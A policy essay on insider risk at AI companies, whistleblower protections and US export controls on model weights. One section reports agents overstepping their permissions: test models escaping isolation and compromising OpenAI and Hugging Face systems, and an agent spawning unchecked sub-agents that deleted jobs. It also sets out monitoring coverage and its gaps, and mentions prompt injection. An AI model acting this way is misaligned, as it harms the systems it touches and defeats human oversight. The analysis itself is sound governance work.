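Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many insider cases it finds or how quickly it finds them. Known cases at AI and technology companies give a rough idea of the delay, measured below from the first reported copying or misuse to the company's discovery of it.

| Company and insider | Delay | How the company found out |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Levandowski | About 10 months | Forensic check after colleagues followed him |
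| Google, Ding | About 19 months | Tip from outside |
| xAI, Li (alleged) | 17 days | Review of its own logs |
| OpenAI, engineer who returned to Apple (alleged) | Up to 4 months | Forensic work for Apple's lawsuit |
| Anthropic, contractors | Several weeks | Tip from outside |

The Anthropic case involved contractors at companies that label training data. They exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including the unreleased Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Nobody took model weights. Anthropic learned of the access only when someone else reported it in April 2026, and cut it off within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

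Five cases are too few to establish an average, and they leave out thefts that nobody noticed. The companies' own routine monitoring caught only one of the five. In the earlier example, where methods improved threefold a year, a twofold gain lasted 7.6 months. Google took longer than that to detect the theft in both of its cases.

### What the controls cost

Tents slow research when someone outside the project knows something the team needs. A team working on data may not learn that another team has already tried its idea, and an engineer may spend a week on a fault that a colleague has fixed. OpenAI's first version was particularly rigid. "You either had everything or nothing," a person familiar with the policy told the Financial Times. Maginative reports that OpenAI has since refined the approach.

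Whether a tent is worthwhile depends on how much it slows the company compared with how much it slows competitors. If it makes a company's research 10 percent slower, the company loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. It gains only if secrecy keeps competitors from its methods for longer than that. A four-month lead after o1's release would be long enough, but a lead of a few weeks on a small improvement would not. A sensible policy would put a few recent and valuable methods inside tents and leave the rest of the company open.

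Security also takes people away from other work. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in 2026, and some researchers left model training to help. Its product teams stopped work on most new features. OpenAI said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The companies did much of this work to contain AI models, so not all of the effort went into guarding secrets from staff.

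Secrecy makes internal criticism harder, because people can't question an experiment they don't know about. People on a restricted project who all chose the same approach may overlook a flaw, including a safety problem, that an outsider would have seen at once. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to show complete versions of its risk reports to at least 200 employees, and versions with few redactions to all staff with ordinary clearance. Those readers can challenge the company's conclusions, but reading a risk report is no substitute for seeing the research.

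Stricter vetting can also lead to suspicion of people from particular countries. The published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention nationality, and there is no public evidence that either company restricts access by nationality. The risk remains because many of the companies' researchers come from abroad and officials often describe the threat as Chinese. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent.

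Nationality is also a poor guide to who will leak. The suits by Waymo, xAI and Apple all concern employees who went to other American companies. Driving away Chinese researchers who would otherwise stay in the United States would give competitors their knowledge. Rules based on a person's role and behaviour avoid this problem. For example, an alert for a large upload shortly before a resignation works equally well whatever the employee's nationality.

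Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for "concerning behavior by insiders", human or artificial. This could catch a case like Ding's much earlier. Even if it treats everyone alike, it could also make employees reluctant to look up a colleague's work, complain about a manager or raise a safety concern, for fear of how it will look in the logs. A company can reduce this harm by monitoring its sensitive systems but not people's private accounts, telling staff what it records, and having a person investigate before it accuses anyone.

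### AI agents with an employee's access

AI agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line or a file system. At AI companies they write code, run experiments and produce training data. They often have the same permissions as the employee who started them, so they are also insiders under a definition based on access.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes staff using Claude Opus 4.6 throughout the company's research, both with and without a human operator. Anthropic later said it was running too many agents for conventional access controls and monitoring to handle. An approval system designed for a few requests a day from people can't easily process thousands from software.

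Agents have already exceeded their permissions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, says that models in an internal security test got around the controls isolating them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as systems at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

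A more ordinary and perhaps more typical incident happened at Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this, because neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents were monitored. Staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared, so they might not have noticed if an agent had copied files instead.

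Anthropic's monitoring coverage varied widely in the first half of 2026. One AI monitor read all the extended reasoning and output of common types of agent. A second, which also read the instructions, checked 25 percent of the important actions by common coding agents, 0.2 percent of other traffic involving tools and 0.02 percent of everything else. Researchers then read about 50 suspicious records a week. A tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has fixed. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

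OpenAI's newer system checks every piece of text that a monitored model generates and passes anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims for the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has broken a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

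In some ways AI agents are easier to control than people. A company can record everything an agent does without invading anyone's privacy, restrict it to a single folder and shut it down at once. When a task ends, the company can also erase what the agent learned, which is impossible with an employee who resigns. But an agent can read far more than a person in the same time, and many copies of one model may share the same fault. Outsiders can also mislead an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document that it reads.

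Two-person approval needs care when AI agents are involved. In 2025, Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine changes to its code. If one copy of a model writes a change and another approves it, the review is less independent than a colleague's would be, because both copies may make the same mistake. Requiring a person to approve access to weights is safer.

Agents can also undo the separation between projects. An agent that searches all of the company's code to answer a question may bring a method from one project into another without being asked to. The simplest defence is to give each agent only the access that both its user and its task require. That makes the agent less useful, since much of its value comes from finding things its user didn't know about.

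## OpenAI and Leopold Aschenbrenner: where confidentiality meets safety disclosure

Confidentiality agreements cover almost everything employees learn at work, including evidence that their employer is doing something dangerous. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and told staff he had leaked information. He had worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He says the alleged leak was a harmless planning document, and that OpenAI also held against him his earlier warning to the board that the company's secrets were too easy to steal.

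### Two accounts of the dismissal

Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, and that it was unclear what either had leaked. That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in 2023 he had written down ideas about the safety and security measures needed before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can. He said he sent the document to three outside researchers for comment, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. He also said that a link to internal slides did not work for outsiders.

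Aschenbrenner says that when he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line was harmless because OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for the Superalignment team. He also says colleagues often asked outsiders to comment on safety ideas.

Aschenbrenner had earlier written a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to keep foreign spies from stealing model weights or key methods. After what he describes as a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and HR gave him a formal warning. He says that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him this warning was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. He also says a company lawyer had asked him about his loyalty and how much security he thought AGI would need.

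OpenAI said it appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns but that "this did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article. In both his account and OpenAI's, the alleged leak led to his dismissal, but they differ on whether the document contained anything confidential and whether the memo was a deciding factor. OpenAI may have meant that it objected to how he raised his concerns, but an employee who gets a warning for writing to the board would see little difference.

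Outsiders can't judge who is right because the planning document, the memo and the written warning aren't public. It also isn't clear which security incident Aschenbrenner meant. The Times connected the memo to a breach in early 2023, when a hacker read an internal forum where employees discussed the design of OpenAI's technology. But OpenAI says it dealt with that breach and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined, according to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*. He says the incident he was referring to happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, so he may have meant a different one.

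OpenAI told its employees about the hack in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. The news came out more than a year later, when two people spoke anonymously to the Times about what the newspaper called sensitive company information. The two probably broke the same kind of rule that OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of breaking.

### Agreements that covered criticism

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, distinguishes trade secrets from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give no competitive advantage. An ordinary confidentiality agreement covers both the training recipe and a test result showing that a model deceives its users, even though the test result may be useless to a competitor.

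OpenAI's exit agreements went further. They forbade former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

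Aschenbrenner also refused to sign, giving up close to $1 million in shares. OpenAI had dismissed him just before his first shares were due to vest, so it was offering him something new, which is closer to ordinary severance. Kokotajlo, by contrast, stood to lose pay he had already earned.

After Vox published the terms in May 2024, Sam Altman apologised. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that leaked documents suggested he had known, because he and other executives had signed papers containing the terms. In a 2025 court declaration described by Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, alleged that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew.

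On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. NBC Los Angeles reports that it also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them. Former employees still had to keep OpenAI's technical secrets.

### The call for a right to warn

Twelve days later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven came from OpenAI, and six of those signed anonymously. The group argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

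The signatories asked companies to stop banning risk-related criticism, to tolerate it openly, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. They accepted that employees should first use a good anonymous process where one exists, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They also accepted that companies could protect trade secrets when employees raise concerns openly, but did not say what should happen when the information about a danger is itself a trade secret.

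### Who can report what, and to whom

| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1833(b), US federal law | Any individual | A trade secret, to expose a suspected violation of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal |
| SB 53, California | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate |
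| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A suspected violation of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | The company or public authorities; the public in some cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed US law | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, dangers that a company fails to address | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors |

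Section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code, which the Defend Trade Secrets Act added, protects people who make a qualifying report from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law. Someone suing over retaliation for such a report can also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in court under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and they cannot collect exemplary damages or legal fees from an employee they failed to notify. But the section does not stop a company from firing the person who made the report, and it does not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

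SB 53 fills part of that gap. Since January 2026 it has barred companies that train the largest models from punishing covered employees for reporting a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. FindLaw's copy of the statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

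An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report, according to FindLaw's text of the whistleblower section. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform directors every quarter.

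Before passing the bill, legislators removed contractors from its protections, according to a California Assembly analysis, although companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that limited which employees qualify. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear who counts as a covered employee. The term might include everyone who works on information security, because the theft of weights can be a critical safety incident, or only a few members of the safety team. The state's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, which is trivial for these companies, so employees depend mainly on their own lawsuits.

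The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group than SB 53, including whistleblowers' relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The AI Act extends the directive to cover breaches of the Act. Whistleblowers may go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. They may disclose a trade secret if they reasonably believe this is necessary to reveal the breach. Details vary because each country implements the directive through its own laws. The protections generally don't cover reports of a danger that breaches no relevant law.

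The main federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover contractors and not require a minimum number of likely deaths. Someone who won a claim could get their job back and twice their lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. Senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. A year later, BillTrack50 still listed its referral to a committee as the last action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress takes over in January 2027, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three broader proposals to regulate advanced AI that were before Congress in early December. None would override stronger state laws, so California could keep its protections if one passed.

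Aschenbrenner's memo would fit the federal bill well, which covers any security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI. But the bill requires that people who receive internal reports "work for" the company, and OpenAI might argue that an outside director doesn't. Under SB 53, Aschenbrenner would have had to connect the weak security to a catastrophic risk or show that OpenAI was breaking the law, for example by ignoring its own published security framework. That framework must cover how the company protects unreleased weights, but it doesn't have to cover training methods. None of the American laws would have protected him for sending the planning document to outside researchers.

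### A dangerous result that reveals a secret method

Suppose an engineer at a large Californian company discovers that a secret reinforcement learning method has enabled an unreleased model to guide a novice through making a deadly virus. The managers plan to release the model with weak safeguards. The engineer can report what the model did, which test showed it and what the managers decided without mentioning any training settings. This might be enough for an official to start asking questions. But because the method created the ability, the official may need to understand the method to find out which other models are affected.

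Reporting inside the company doesn't reveal secrets to outsiders. But if only a dozen people know about the method, the anonymous channel may not hide the engineer's identity. The institute notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the person who made a report.

If the managers do nothing, the engineer can go to the state attorney general. SB 53 would protect an engineer whose job includes managing such risks, and its whistleblower section has no exception for trade secrets. The attorney general can share the report with other parts of government but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets. The public cannot demand a copy under the state's records law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the act, contains these provisions.

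An engineer whose only job is to make training runs efficient might not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report of a violation, such as a false public statement about the model's risks. However, according to FindLaw's text of the law, it does not restrict employers from acting against employees who break trade secret confidentiality. Section 1833(b) could block a lawsuit over disclosing the method, but not a dismissal. The engineer would therefore be safer leaving the method out of the report and letting officials ask the company for it.

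If the planned release would break no law, SB 53 still protects a covered engineer's report, but the federal immunity doesn't apply because it covers only suspected violations. A lawsuit over disclosing the method would probably count as retaliation under SB 53, though a court would have to decide. The engineer should talk to a lawyer before reporting, and can do so without describing the method in detail.

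Copying the training code as evidence would be a mistake. Section 1833(b) does not excuse unlawful access to files, and an upload to a personal account would look much like the uploads that led to the cases against Ding and Li. A record of where the company keeps the test results would give investigators most of what they need. Publishing the method would be worse, because it would destroy the secret and show everyone how to build a model with the same ability.

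If a model deceives its developer outside a test to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, SB 53 requires the company to report this to the state within 15 days. Missing the deadline would be a violation, which any employee could report.

### How strict should the rules be?

Companies have good reasons not to let each employee decide what is safe to share. Aschenbrenner edited his document himself before sending it, and even if he judged correctly, the next person might not. A company can't take back a method once outsiders know it. A broad right to publish would also give thieves an excuse, since someone who sent training files to a friend at another laboratory could claim they wanted a second opinion on safety. If a method makes models more dangerous, keeping it secret protects the public too.

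These reasons justify strict rules about methods and files, but not OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism, because a former employee can criticise a company's neglect of safety without revealing how it trains its models. In *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the Institute for Law & AI warns that companies can use broad confidentiality agreements to neutralise whistleblower laws unless the law makes such agreements unenforceable.

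Critics also argue that legal protection does little if retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's rule on proof was designed for disputes like this, but concerns about a product's effect on children might not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

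AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the federal bill to forbid confidentiality agreements that discourage reporting. It also wants the bill to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Companies could reasonably object that employees would decide when a channel is futile. The bill could answer much of that objection by protecting public warnings only about the danger itself and requiring employees to disclose the technical method only to officials.

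Officials also need the authority and expertise to act on the warnings they receive. The institute points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and needs access to people who understand AI. An engineer who follows every rule could therefore report a serious risk and see nothing happen, which would make an anonymous call to a journalist more tempting.

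## The US rule on exporting model weights: AI know-how as controlled technology

A company can normally share its own trade secrets with anyone, but export controls limit that freedom. In the United States, anyone who wants to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Its regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so emailing the design of a controlled chip to another country is an export, just like shipping the chip. A wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison, compared with 15 for economic espionage, and prosecutors don't have to show that anyone stole the information or that a foreign government benefited.

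In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added the weights of the most capable AI models to its export control list. Four months later the government announced that it would withdraw the rule, which it had never enforced. The rule still shows which AI secrets officials thought they could control and which they left out.

### When reading a file is an export

If a Chinese citizen on a work visa at a California chip designer reads a design file for a controlled AI chip, US rules treat this as an export to China, even if the file never leaves the building. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and her employer needs a licence for it.

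The regulations, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines, treat the export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the engineer had since become a Canadian citizen, her employer would have exported the file to Canada and might not have needed a licence. Green-card holders don't count as foreign persons, so Google could have shown Linwei Ding controlled files without a licence once he had his green card, though taking them to China would still have been an export.

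A deemed export requires a release, meaning that the foreign person actually learns something about the technology. The bureau explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is the ability to open a file. But a colleague who explains the controlled design to the foreign person over lunch has released it, even without sharing a file. Deemed-export law therefore covers conversations, which leave trade secret owners with little evidence and would also be hard for the government to detect.

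John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, was sentenced to four years in prison for breaking similar rules on military technology. He had let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with restricted data from an Air Force drone project.

### What the weights rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled the weights of closed models, meaning those whose developers had not published them, if training had taken at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. If 25,000 chips each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, reaching that total would take about 116 days:

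10^26 / (25,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 10^7 seconds

Sending such weights to any country required a licence, and the bureau would normally refuse one outside a group of 18 partners that included Japan, Britain and Taiwan. But companies headquartered in those places could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions.

The bureau chose to control weights because architectures and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. Anyone who obtained the code would still need thousands of advanced chips to train a model, and the bureau controlled those separately. Someone with the weights could run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. The bureau also worried that a single leak could be permanent, because weights are easy to copy.

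The rule had several exclusions:

- **Published weights.** The bureau judged that their benefits, including for safety research, outweighed the risks for the time being.
- **Weaker closed models.** If a model was no more capable than the best published one, nobody would have much reason to steal it.
- **Use over the internet.** Customers abroad could still send questions to a controlled model.
- **Foreign staff.** Companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could give their foreign employees access to weights without a deemed-export licence.

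Because of the last exclusion, the rule did little to restrict insiders. A Chinese engineer at OpenAI's California office could still work with the weights.

The rule also left out training recipes, although the bureau acknowledged that secret methods helped closed developers get more capable models from the same computing power. A better recipe could take a model outside the rule. The weights of a model trained with public methods using 1.2 × 10^26 operations would need an export licence, but a company whose secret method was twice as efficient could train an equally capable model with 6 × 10^25 operations and export the weights without one.

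The exclusion for weaker models would have narrowed the rule as published models improved. After Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026, the rule would probably have covered only closed models that scored higher than it did.

### From a rule to a letter

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced it was withdrawing the rule. It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). These complaints apply more to the rule's limits on chip sales than to its control of weights, because the rule set chip quotas for much of the world, while hardly any company had yet trained a model above the threshold.

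The government then went a year without restricting weights or models directly. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It followed a warning from another company that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lawfare reports that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

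The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, whom the 2025 rule would have exempted. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. The controls ended on 30 June, according to the timeline in HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

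The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. Customers see a model's answers but not its weights or code, and the bureau had long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export. Commerce could argue that competitors can distil a model from its answers. Harvard Law Review replies that programmers can also, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet giving a foreigner the finished program is not a deemed export. The government would have a stronger case for restricting Anthropic's foreign staff than its customers, because employees who work directly with weights have access to the technology itself.

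In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally cancelled the 2025 rule. Under the replacement, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The bureau mentions "algorithmic theft" as one thing a hostile country could do with advanced models, but the new restrictions apply to chips and computing power, not to algorithms. As of December 2026, no general rule has replaced the 2025 control on weights, though the government could send another letter.

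### Radios, encryption and the official list

The control list also covers communications equipment and encryption, which the bureau has regulated for much longer than AI.

| Technology | What decides whether it is controlled | Where the rules are looser |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave amplifiers | Frequency, bandwidth and power, for example over 75 watts at 2.7 to 2.9 gigahertz | Some exports for civil telecommunications |
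| Encryption software | What the software does | Mass-market products |
| AI weights (2025 rule) | Operations used in training | Published weights and weaker closed models |

The US government controls design information for listed telecommunications equipment because of the equipment it helps to build, so officials don't have to judge how clever the design is. An inspector can instead measure properties of the equipment, such as an amplifier's power and frequency.

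Encryption is more like AI because the product itself is information. The bureau controls encryption software because of what it can do, not what a reader could learn from it. It also restricts personal help, so an engineer who uses American technology to help a foreign company develop controlled encryption may need a licence even if the underlying algorithm is public. Under a similar rule for AI, a former OpenAI engineer could need a licence to help a foreign laboratory stabilise its training runs. The rule would cover know-how, but also much of the engineer's ordinary skill.

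In February 2024 the White House's National Science and Technology Council issued a separate list of 18 areas of critical and emerging technology that could matter for national security. The list includes AI, communications and networking, gas turbine engines and space systems. It supports the comparison with Motorola's radios in one respect, since officials consider both AI and communications strategically important.

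The official list doesn't show that secrets in the two fields are worth the same amount. The council gave no prices and said the list did not rank priorities for policy or funding. The AI heading covers both a leading company's best training method and techniques that students learn from textbooks. A court valuing an AI secret would still need evidence like Motorola's.

### Could a rule cover training recipes?

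Export controls generally don't cover published information or research that universities intend to publish, so they don't restrict DeepSeek's published method for training reasoning models. A control on training methods could cover only those that companies keep secret, and a company could escape it by publishing. The 2025 rule had the same gap, since a developer needed a licence to send secret weights to a customer in Brazil but not to publish them online.

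Secret methods are hard to define in an export rule. A developer can count the operations in a training run, but there is no similar count for a method. The bureau could try to control any method with a compute-equivalent gain of at least two, but the gain may depend on the size of the model and on which other methods the company already uses. It also shrinks as public methods improve. An engineer couldn't know whether a new idea needed a licence until someone had tested it. The threshold also wouldn't cover knowledge of failed experiments, which have no gain to measure.

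Mayer Brown suggests that once the government has identified technical parameters for the AI models that concern it, it could put those models in a temporary category of the control list. This would work better for models than for recipes. Designs for advanced chips are already easier to control because they relate to equipment with measurable performance. Some of Google's chip designs might have fallen under those controls, but Ding's knowledge of how to organise a training cluster would be harder to classify.

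The First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits what the government can do. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish encryption source code. In 1999 an appeals panel held that the rule was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get permission before speaking). The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before there was a final ruling.

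The First Amendment would probably protect training recipes more than weights. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that it likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint". *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) distinguishes source code, which people use to express ideas to one another, from weights, which work mainly as instructions for machines. Another Lawfare article disagrees, arguing that language models have a claim to protection as "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. Since the question is open, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights.

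A private transfer is legally easier to restrict than publication. In 1978 an appeals court heard the case of an American company that had given a French one technical help with missile parts. The court read the export law narrowly but upheld its limits on such help. A ban on giving a secret training recipe to a foreign military laboratory would therefore have a better chance in court than a rule requiring researchers to get permission before publishing.

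### Is control worth the cost?

Trade secret law relies on owners to protect their own information. But a company may spend too little on security, because much of the harm from stolen weights could fall on the public. It may also decide that sharing its technology is good business even if the recipient is dangerous. A licensing rule lets the government intervene before a theft or a deliberate transfer, while a lawsuit usually comes afterwards. The case for intervening early is strongest for weights, because nobody can undo a leak of them.

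Such a rule would heavily burden foreign researchers. If an American laboratory needed a licence before a Chinese or Indian engineer could learn about a training method, it might keep that person off its best projects or hire someone else. The rule would also be poorly targeted, because US citizens could read everything without a licence.

Waiting for a licence would also use up part of a method's useful life. A two-month wait would take up about a quarter of the 7.6-month lead in the earlier example. Researchers might also avoid joint projects with foreign universities because they couldn't tell which unpublished results were controlled.

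Enforcement is also weak. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Officials can track chips by serial number, but not software. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, go further, arguing that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

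Despite these objections, a narrow control on the best unpublished weights, with an exemption for a laboratory's own screened staff, could be worthwhile. A large company with lawyers will usually obey a clear rule about where it may store weights, even if the rule can't stop a determined thief. A general licence requirement for training recipes would be much harder to justify, because companies couldn't tell what it covered and officials would rarely detect a violation.

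### Taiwan's approach

Taiwan also licenses exports, but since 2022 its National Security Act has also made it a crime for employees of any nationality to steal trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for use abroad, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The government's published list of these technologies includes making chips at 14 nanometres or below.

In August 2025 prosecutors brought the first case under this law over secrets from TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. They charged Chen Li-ming, who had left TSMC for the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron, and two engineers. Chen allegedly asked the engineers, while they still worked at TSMC, for details of its 2-nanometre process to help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines and win TSMC's business. Prosecutors sought 14 years in prison for Chen, on several charges, and nine and seven years for the engineers.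 That December they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary.

Tokyo Electron is a private company from a friendly country, so American prosecutors would have had trouble calling this economic espionage. Taiwan's law requires intent to use the secret abroad, but not intent to help a foreign government. That difference could have mattered in Ding's case, because he was already discussing a job with a Beijing start-up when he made his first uploads.

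An American version of this law would let foreign engineers do their jobs and would not restrict published research. But it would still need a list of protected technologies, and a training recipe is harder to specify than a chip process, which can be listed by its size. The law also would not stop the first leak, because prosecutors could act only after someone had taken the secret or tried to.
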